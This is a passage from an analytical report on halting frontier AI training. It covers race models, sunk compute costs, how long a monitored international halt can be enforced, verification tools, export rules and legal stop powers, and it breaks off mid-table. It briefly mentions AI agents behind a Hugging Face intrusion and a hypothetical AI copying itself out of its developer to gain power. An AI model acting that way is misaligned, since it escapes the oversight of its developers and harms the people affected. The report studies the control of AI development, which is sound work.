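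The lower range may be the relevant one for AI, because the firms in this model care only about profits. A hazard that most people would find intolerable could still be too small to outweigh faster growth in profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to others. They also assume that everyone knows how much capability current safety knowledge can handle, but AI researchers do not know this.

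Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals learn about a new model only when its developer deploys it, a firm can build a lead in private that is permanent by the time its rival responds. With the values above and a discount rate of 3 per unit of time, pacing remains possible if the delay before rivals learn of a model is at most about 0.35 units when the hazard is 0.8, or about 0.6 units when it is 0.9. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

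Which model fits better depends partly on who is racing. Companies that already earn billions from AI and could survive in second place resemble the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Two governments that each believe second place means domination by the other are closer to the players in Tan's model.

### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and analysed the choices of 338 people. Each participant played a company developing a technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round.

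A safe choice moved the player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more immediately. It earned 2.4 if the opponent chose safely and 2 if they did not, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe choice. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a fixed maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

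Under these rules, two players who always played safe would earn an average of 59 each. Two who always played unsafe would earn about 61 each when the maximum was 10 percent, 27 when it was 60 percent and 7 when it was 90 percent. In the two riskier groups, two players who always played unsafe would therefore be worse off than if both had always played safe, yet players in all three groups often made unsafe choices.

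The data supported neither hypothesis that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Players did not play significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

The main positive findings come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions after the first round. The clearest predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. For a player who had chosen safely and was level with the opponent, this raised the odds by about 80 to 90 percent. When both had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, although this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to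 make more unsafe choices later.

These patterns fit models in which each side's restraint depends on the other's. They do not prove that one player's unsafe choice caused the next, because both choices also reflected earlier events in the race.

In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. That made the experiment closer to a test of Tan's liability remedy, under which the winner also pays for its own risks, and it did not test his central claim. Raising the maximum penalty from 60 to 90 percent made no clear difference, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on larger penalties to slow a race. But the players were members of the public competing for small sums, and they had no way to agree on a halt or enforce one.

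## How compute already built raises the cost of stopping

Developers would have a reason to resist a halt even without rivals, because they have already paid for chips and data centres. In theory, a rational decision-maker ignores this sunk cost because it is the same whether the project continues or stops.

But the equipment that money bought can still earn something. Those future earnings do count, and the owner no longer has to pay for the equipment to get them.

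### What the owner still stands to earn

Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and then earns 20 a year after running costs for ten years, or 200 in total, ignoring discounting. The owner loses a profit of 100 if the government forbids the data centre before construction, but loses the full 200 if the government closes it on the day it opens.

A ban only on training would let the owner keep the earnings from running existing models. If those earnings are 60 percent of the planned total, the owner loses 80.

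| Earnings left after the government acts | Loss if it acts before construction | Loss if it acts after construction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 80 |
| 40% | 100 | 120 |
| 20% | 100 | 160 |
| None (closure) | 100 | 200 |

If a ban on training leaves the data centre with 60 percent of its original earnings, the loss is the same whether or not the data centre has already been built. It would still earn 120, so an investor would have built it even under the ban, for a profit of 20 instead of 100. Construction raises the loss only when the remaining earnings would not cover the cost of building, which here means less than half of the original earnings. Compute already built therefore makes a halt more expensive only if it needs further training to pay for itself.

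The loss also shrinks over time. After five years, closing the data centre would cost the owner 100, and a training ban that left 60 percent of the centre's earnings intact would cost 40.

Low running costs keep old equipment in use. Suppose the 20 a year consists of 30 in revenue minus 10 for electricity and staff. An investor needs to expect at least 20 a year in revenue before building, but an owner will keep the data centre open as long as revenue is above 10. This is a case of the hysteresis described earlier. Bankruptcy would not change this, because whoever bought the chips would face the same running costs. A financial crash could therefore slow construction but still leave developers with plenty of cheap compute for training.

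### How much companies have built and promised

According to the research group Epoch AI, the capacity of newly added AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that rate, about 60 percent of all the capacity ever added is less than a year old. A government that delayed a halt by a year would face about 2.5 times as much compute, although the earnings at stake would grow more slowly if prices fell.

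Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their combined plans for the year at $720 billion to $740 billion, not all of it for AI. The International Energy Agency expects $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

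Some of these companies now spend more cash than their operations generate. In the quarter that ended in September, Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion in cash, and it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt that year for the build-out, about five times the total for 2023 (Moltzen, 2026, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*). The Federal Reserve also found that seven companies have about $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

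Anthropic's share offering in November raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*.

### Contracts that work like sunk costs

Anthropic has spent little on its own data centres. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). By November, its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic may have to make some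 of these payments even if it doesn't use the capacity.

Halting saves a company neither the money it has already spent nor the payments it cannot escape, so both affect its choices in the same way. Anthropic could still afford a short halt. It had $131 billion on hand in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and received about $79 billion from the share offering. The total would cover the first year's commitments almost three times over, but less than half of those through the end of 2030. For a longer halt, Anthropic would depend on revenue from existing models.

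Contract terms can greatly change the cost of stopping. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. At the start of December 2026, the remaining payments came to about $37.5 billion, but cancelling would have cost only about $3.75 billion. Such clauses make a halt cheaper for the tenant but leave the landlord with the risk of empty buildings, so the landlord will probably charge a higher rent.

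### Losses to owners and losses to society

The owner's loss is often a poor measure of society's loss. If a halt cancels a data centre before construction begins, the steel, chips and labour remain available for other uses. The tenant may still owe rent, but that only transfers money to the landlord.

In the example, suppose 30 of the 80 units the owner loses under a ban on training would have come from taking a competitor's customers. The competitor keeps that business, so society loses 50. If the government compensates the owner in full, 80 moves from taxpayers to the owner and society's loss stays at 50, apart from the cost of raising the tax. Society's loss could be more than 50, because customers often value a service at more than they pay for it.

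Falling share prices mostly reflect profits that investors no longer expect, so an estimate that already includes those lost profits would count most of the same loss twice if it also included the fall in share prices.

Transfers still affect the ability to halt, because those who would lose money will fight a halt. The benefit of lower risk would be spread across everyone, while much of the financial loss would fall on a few companies with money for lawyers and lobbyists. Their lenders, which Moltzen says include pension funds, insurers, private lenders and banks, would have reason to join them. Chip makers are exposed too, since they often guarantee the future value of chips that borrowers pledge as collateral (樊, 2026, *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese account of the Federal Reserve's findings). In the price formula, this opposition would lower the stopping probability *q* even if the cost to society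 were small.

Compensation could weaken opposition to a halt, but promising it in advance encourages more building. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and would earn 200, but investors see a 50 percent chance that the government will close it on its opening day. Expected earnings are then 100, which only just covers construction, so a cautious investor would hold back. If the government promises to replace all lost earnings, the investor makes a profit of 100 either way and will build. A government could limit this effect by announcing a date after which new projects would not qualify for compensation.

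Defaults could turn a transfer into a real loss by making banks cut lending to companies unrelated to AI. *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and others that finance the build-out. AI's share of new investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies rose from less than 6 percent in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026, according to 樊.

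The banks would lose far less than the full trillion, because borrowers such as Amazon could repay them from their other businesses. A crash might also come without a halt. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that the valuations of AI companies depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". A halt after such a crash would destroy less value, because investors would already have written off much of it.

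### Evidence from coal, oil and gas

Climate researchers have studied the same problem for longer. They use "carbon lock-in" to describe how existing power stations, factories and vehicles keep emissions going, and "stranded assets" for equipment or reserves that lose their value early, often because of new policies.

In *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* (2010), Davis, Caldeira and Matthews estimated that the equipment then in use would emit another 496 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over its lifetime. That would have brought warming to about 1.3°C above pre-industrial levels, so they concluded that the most threatening sources had yet to be built.

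Nine years later, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) put the figure at 658 billion tonnes in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*. To keep a 50 to 66 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, the world could emit only another 420 to 580 billion tonnes. Power stations then planned or under construction would add 188 billion. In 2010, governments could still have met that target by restricting new equipment alone, but by 2019 they would also have had to retire some of the old equipment early or use it less.

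This kind of lock-in depends on how long and how intensively owners use their equipment, not on a physical limit. The estimate of 658 billion tonnes therefore has a range of 226 to 1,479 billion. Governments can pay owners to retire equipment early. Germany, for example, agreed to pay the utilities RWE and LEAG up to €4.35 billion for closing their brown-coal power stations ahead of schedule.

Investors outside the energy industry also stand to lose from climate policy. *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues, 2022) traced more than 43,000 oil and gas production assets to their ultimate owners. It found that plausible changes in expectations about climate policy could wipe out more than $1 trillion of future profits. Most of the loss would fall on private investors, overwhelmingly in rich countries and partly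 through pension funds. Some of the same kinds of investor increasingly hold AI debt.

A halt to AI training should be easier to afford than an equally abrupt end to coal. A data centre can serve customers without training a stronger model, but a coal-fired power station cannot sell electricity without emitting carbon dioxide. Most chips are also useful for only a few years, while power stations last for decades. The climate evidence is therefore a better guide to how delay and ownership affect a halt than to how much it would cost.

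### What keeps the cost down

By January 2026, Nvidia's H100 chip, once the industry standard, brought in less than 10 percent of the company's AI revenue, and the newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). These figures cover sales of new chips, so they do not measure what an old chip can still earn. But Anthropic's contracts also suggest that chips have short useful lives. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases. Buildings and grid connections last longer than chips, but they also have more uses outside AI.

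A government could reduce the cost of a later halt by limiting new training sites and letting the chips at existing ones wear out. The cost would not fall if companies kept replacing old chips with larger numbers of new ones.

Moving compute from training to serving customers would preserve much of its value, though how much is uncertain. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. To fill all that capacity with paying work, the company would have to provide about five times as much service. Its revenue in that half-year was 14 times that of a year earlier, so demand might catch up fairly soon. But if every developer switched its training chips to serving customers at once, prices would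 fall.

The value preserved also depends on who else halts. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice, and if the company stopped alone, they could move to rivals whose models kept improving. If every frontier developer stopped, customers would have no such rival to move to, so an industry-wide halt could cost each company less than halting alone.

Large data centres also make a halt easier to enforce, because outsiders can find and count them, and inspectors can watch a few enormous sites more easily than thousands of small ones. Epoch AI tracks the largest by name, owner, user and computing power, and reports that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

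The price formula gives a rough comparison of these effects. Suppose the earlier values for *B* and *L*, 10 and 100, already include 10 units spent on compute, which would be useless after a halt. Once companies have spent those 10 units, a halt no longer saves that expense. Warnings come in 14 percent of cases, so the bracket falls by 1.4, from 4.1 to 2.7. If development will happen anyway, the ability to stop at *q* = 0.5 is then worth 1.35 instead of 2.05. To make up the difference, easier inspection would have to raise *q* to about 0.76.

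The holder should also ask for a little more evidence before halting, because the minimum chance of danger that justifies acting on a warning rises from about 2 percent to about 4 percent. Both effects are smaller if the chips can serve customers during a halt, but chips that stay in use would let someone who secretly broke the halt train a new model faster.

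## How long an agreed halt can be enforced

If two countries agree to halt training but keep their chips running for customers, either could secretly use some of those chips to train a stronger model. Gan (2026) found in *Agreements Have a Clock* that such an agreement weakens every month, even if both countries comply, because both keep adding chips. In the paper's main example, the agreement can hold for about 19 months.

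### How a follower catches up

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind, such as the United States and China. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas and techniques from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer to a leader that has stopped.

Suppose the gap is 100 units, the follower's own research adds 3.4 units a month and diffusion closes 13.2 percent of the gap each month. The follower starts by gaining 16.6 units a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. By the time the gap is 50, it gains only 10 a month, and near the end little more than 3.4. Catching up therefore takes about 12 months. The general formula is

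*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops.

Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments and inferred from them how much diffusion matters. In his full model, which lets research speed up, diffusion at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured this share directly. Scher and colleagues think a US pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The model gives the same figure if the follower learns nothing from the leader.

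### Why one country cannot halt for long

On these figures, a leader can halt alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Gan used the same scenario from his work on ceilings and deadlines, but added the follower, whose own AI can also cause a catastrophe. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader halts for 12 months while safety research continues, the chance falls to 29 percent.

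A joint halt of the same length is only slightly better, with a risk of 27 percent. But a joint halt can last longer, and the risk falls to 7 percent at 24 months and 2.3 percent at 36 months. These results assume that the first country to complete development ends the danger from both programmes. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it is complete, the risk with a 24-month joint halt is 79 percent.

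Some domestic limits raise the overall chance of catastrophe when a rival keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, but with a racing follower it raises the overall chance from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader most in the last and most dangerous stage, which gives the follower time to reach that stage too.

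### Why the response window shrinks

During a joint halt, the capability gap stays the same, but computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. A secret programme that began a year into the halt would therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that began on the first day.

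The leader has to discover the breach and restart its own development before the follower overtakes it. The time it has to do this, the response window, falls from 12 months at the start of the halt to 8.6 months at month 12 and 5.7 months at month 24. The window shrinks by less than half each year because, in the model, extra chips do not speed up diffusion. A rule that gave inspectors ten months to find a breach would work at the start of the halt but would allow too much time a year later.

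### What each country gains by cheating

Gan then asks whether the two countries would keep the agreement. He gives survival a value of 1 and control over the future a value of 4, which the countries share equally unless one advances while the other halts. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both halt, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. A country loses 0.8 by advancing and 0.2 by halting.

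| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both halt | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It halts while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance.

Monitoring can change that. If inspectors discover a breach in time, the other country restarts and the country that cheated gets only 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the other country gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting.

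Let *m* be the average rate at which inspectors discover a breach, per month, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that a breach stays hidden for the whole window is e^(−*mw*), so cheating is worth 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*) on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5. A country therefore has no reason to cheat if

*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

The number ξ measures the temptation to break out, which rises as a successful breach becomes more valuable relative to keeping the agreement. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

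### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

A joint halt is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 × *m*, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. That much monitoring deters a breach only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

| Month of the halt | Response window, months | Monitoring needed, *m* | Cost to each country | Worth paying? |
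|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

The window reaches 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

Deterring a breach takes much less monitoring than making sure it fails. At the start of the halt, the least monitoring that deters cheating would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a breach in time. To cut a cheat's chance of success from 68 to 10 percent, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, which would cost each of them about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth. The agreement therefore offers little protection against a government that misjudges its own interests or cares more about winning than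 the model assumes.

### What moves the date

| Change from the main example | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
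| Follower relies half as much on diffusion but starts at the same speed | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

With monitoring at half the cost, the model stops at month 31.8, because the planned 36-month halt would end before any later breach could benefit the violator.

Matched safety research makes the joint halt safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk with a 36-month halt by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game raises the payoff of a joint halt from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating then becomes less tempting and both countries will spend more on monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

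Closer rivals have less time to respond to a violation. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months if it broke the agreement at the start of the halt. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, about 3.4 months to respond would be enough, so these rivals could at least begin an agreement.

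Between countries with equally capable AI, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. How long the agreement can hold then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is equivalent to 12 months' progress at full speed, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, but if six months' progress is enough, it can't hold at all.

Most of these dates fall well short of what advocates of a long halt want. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, and the halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last decades.

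### When a race is too dangerous to threaten

The game assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, but the scenario behind the response window assumes 80 percent. At that risk, a race is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2, to each country, while waiting is worth at least zero. A leader that discovered a breach would therefore wait rather than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring will deter it from breaching the halt.

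Safety research during the halt gradually makes a later race less dangerous. By month 6.1, the leader would rather restart than wait, so its threat to restart becomes believable. The shrinking window then ends the agreement at month 10.4. Under the scenario's own risks, that threat can enforce the agreement only between those two dates, and something else would have to keep the countries from cheating for the first six months.

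If the full-speed scenario carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but the countries gain too little from halting to justify much monitoring. The agreement then lasts only until month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 5.3.

The early gap exists partly because a return to racing is the only punishment in the model. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would also use sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project. A country can impose sanctions without joining a dangerous race, so when that danger is high, a threat of sanctions could be more believable than a threat to race. The harm from sanctions would still have to outweigh what the cheating country expected to gain.

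### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs rather than estimating them, and he writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. By his formulas, lowering the value of control from 4 to 3 moves the last date from month 18.9 to about month 30, and raising it to 5 moves the date to about month 14. So the model is better evidence that an agreement weakens as compute grows than that it would fail in any particular month.

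Even when monitoring is good enough for an agreement to hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. The game therefore doesn't show that two distrustful governments would reach an agreement.

The model also treats being overtaken during the halt as a strategic defeat. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the halted leader but then has no one ahead to learn from. The leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still completes development first, at month 39.6. If completing development first is all that matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat. The shrinking window is a serious problem only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because a country could use stronger AI to attack its rival's computer networks.

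A breach by the leader could be harder to respond to. In the main example, the follower always has 12 months to respond, although extra compute would also speed up the leader's secret programme. If the follower's window shrinks too, and the leader needs the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, the last date for enforcing the halt moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

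Besides costing money, inspections may expose a country's secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance carries this risk. Gan leaves out this risk and false alarms, both of which could make an agreement harder to sustain. But his game also covers only one decision at a time, and countries that expect to renew an agreement repeatedly have more to lose by cheating.

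### What limits on chip production would do

The window shrinks in this model only because computing power grows during the halt. If neither country added computing power, a secret programme would be no faster in the second year than on the first day. The window would then stay at about 15 months by Gan's equations, longer than the original 12 because a cheating country would gain no new chips while catching up. The agreement could hold for a full 36-month halt, as long as the payoffs and the cost of monitoring stayed the same.

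Growth in computing power has to stop early. If it stopped at month 12, the window would stay at about 10 months, which is longer than the 6.9 months needed. If it stopped at month 24, the window would stay at about 6.6 months, which is slightly too short.

The model assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, while Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of newly added chips doubles every nine. If that slower rate continued, the agreement would last longer than in the main example.

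Chip production is probably easier to check than chip use, because few companies make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues would track new chips from the factory and let nobody keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. But a production limit would have to cover factories in both countries, and customers would lose the services that the extra chips could have provided.

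Better algorithms could shorten the time a halt can be enforced, even if no one made another chip, because a secret programme could do more with the chips it had. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting some AI research as well as hardware. Research is harder to monitor than chips, and their plan relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance.

### What inspectors can check so far

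Whether monitoring would be cheap enough depends on unfinished technology. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on it. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the tools are not ready to deploy. An agreement to stop training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stay shut. Better tools would make a halt much cheaper by letting the data centres reopen for permitted work.

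AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors could already make training runs extremely hard to hide by combining digital records with site visits and staff interviews. This claim is most plausible for large runs at known sites. Inspectors would find it harder to prove that thousands of busy chips were doing only permitted work, or that no hidden site existed.

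How hard an agreement is to verify also depends on what it permits. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checking that chips only run approved models from checking that permitted training stays within agreed limits. A complete halt to training needs only the first check, which inspectors might do by repeating a sample of the computations. Checking limits on training is technically harder but would let some training continue, and Lui warns against neglecting it.

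Some researchers are trying to check chips from outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current a chip draws matches the work its owner has declared. The method compares the current with a recording of that work, so inspectors would have to make sure the owner had not tampered with the recording. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access until reliable controls exist on the chips themselves.

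Companies could start by regularly reporting what share of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the figures, as Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. He argues that almost every plan for slowing AI without switching off the chips needs such reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think that basic reporting would be too easy to cheat during a slowdown but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent.

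Even an error of that size could matter. In Gan's model, full-speed development uses half of the available compute, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute used. A developer who hid 6 percent of its compute could therefore advance at about a third of full speed.

### The US rule on remote access to chips

A government can also gain time to respond by slowing its rival. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens that to 13.5 months. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9 months.

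A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the follower's own research. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting computing power in other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said it was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round existing export restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is roughly the capacity of 760 H100s, and operators cannot avoid it by splitting the chips between linked data centres. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.

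Anthropic and OpenAI are meanwhile trying to reduce one form of diffusion. They have made distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, more difficult. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported signs that both measures matter, based on unnamed sources:

- The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.
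- Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The chip rule could delay the model further, into 2027.

These are companies' expectations about their own products, not measurements of how fast China as a whole would catch up. Scarcity may also encourage efficiency. On 23 November, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says matches the performance of models about three to four times as large because of its new design.

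Slowing China has both benefits and drawbacks for a future agreement. If Chinese companies advance more slowly, the United States has longer to answer a breach. But if they keep up their speed by replacing what they learned from American models with their own research, that window gets shorter. In Gan's model, cutting diffusion's share of progress from 81 to 41 percent in this way shortens the initial window from 12 to 7.6 months.

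A country that has fallen further behind may also have less reason to keep an agreement that preserves its disadvantage. If the leader would hold 55 percent of control rather than 50, both in a race and under the agreement, the follower gains less from halting and more from a successful breach. The last date then moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

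## Institutions and legal powers that a halt needs

Even if two countries agree to halt and can check on each other, each government still has to make its own companies stop. That requires legal authority, knowledge of where the chips and models are, staff who can judge a warning, a rehearsed procedure, and people who will obey.

A halt can fail if any one of these five parts fails. If each works 90 percent of the time and they fail independently, the halt works 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, of the time. This is roughly the stopping probability *q* in the price formula. Raising *q* to 80 percent would require each part to be about 96 percent reliable.

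The weakest part matters most. If legal authority holds up only 30 percent of the time and each of the other four parts works 90 percent of the time, the halt works about 20 percent of the time. Making one of the other parts perfect would raise that only to 22 percent, but doubling the reliability of legal authority would raise it to 39 percent.

The parts may also fail together, for example because one budget cut weakens them all. If each part works 90 percent of the time, the halt could then work as much as 90 percent of the time. If no two parts ever failed at the same time, it would work only half the time.

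### How stops have failed

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) collected cases from factories, railways, aviation and AI. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, alarms sounded in the control room, but the staff blamed a familiar fault, and a leak killed four workers. At Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013, firefighters dealing with a burning locomotive shut it down as railway instructions directed, which also cut off the air supply to the train's brakes. The train rolled into the town and 47 people died.

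Hugging Face stopped the intrusion of July 2026 without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. During those days a regulator would probably not have known which company to order to stop. The response to the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, had trouble securing compliance because it depended on volunteers. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

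Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system. In 632 cases a stop was possible but nobody had provided for one, and in 506 of those the missing part was legal or institutional. The missing part was usually technical where the harm was physical or the system was an autonomous agent.

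These figures probably overstate how often stops fail, because a stop that prevents all harm seldom makes the news. The legal share also depends on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The incidents involve AI already in use, so they are only indirect evidence about halting a training run.

### The off switch

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe the "off switch" that their employer, MIRI, wants governments to build. The switch consists of the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. It could shut down models already in use as well as halt training.

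A switch for halting advanced AI development would need a quick way to find and shut down unsafe systems and projects, and a way to confirm that nobody was developing dangerous AI anywhere else. The US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states could hold it. The switch would have several levels, so the holder could stop one kind of activity for a short time without stopping everything. A first version might cover only the United States.

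Much of the design is still undecided. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions on AI governance, including who would be in the chain of command, how many false alarms to accept and which components take longest to build. They also ask whether a US president could legally halt AI development tomorrow. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) raise similar doubts about lawmakers' plans for kill switches, because it is unclear who would use one, what it would shut off and when.

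Barnett and Scher think people who oppose a halt could still support having the ability to impose one, as the July 2026 statement by AI employees suggests. The monitoring needed for a halt would also help governments deal with terrorism and other security threats. But it is much harder to agree on who should have this ability than to agree that someone should.

One possible trigger for a halt is a "warning shot", a disaster that reveals the danger without destroying the ability to respond. For example, an AI might copy itself out of its developer's computers and try to gain power. Governments would first contain the emergency, then pause AI development for months or years while they prepared a longer moratorium. MIRI suggests that the United States could pause alone if it were confident that other countries' AI was not yet a threat, and use its pause as leverage for a global one. Narrow AI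 for medicine and biology could continue during the moratorium.

A warning shot may never come, so MIRI thinks governments might have to act without one. Even if one comes, it may not persuade them to act. No government halted frontier training after the Hugging Face breach, for example.

### What governments can order now

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards, company policies and other documents on AI up to early October 2026. Only seven contain a binding rule on stopping. Six of these give a public authority some power to order a stop:

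| Government | Law | Who can give the order | What the order can do |
|---|---|---|---|
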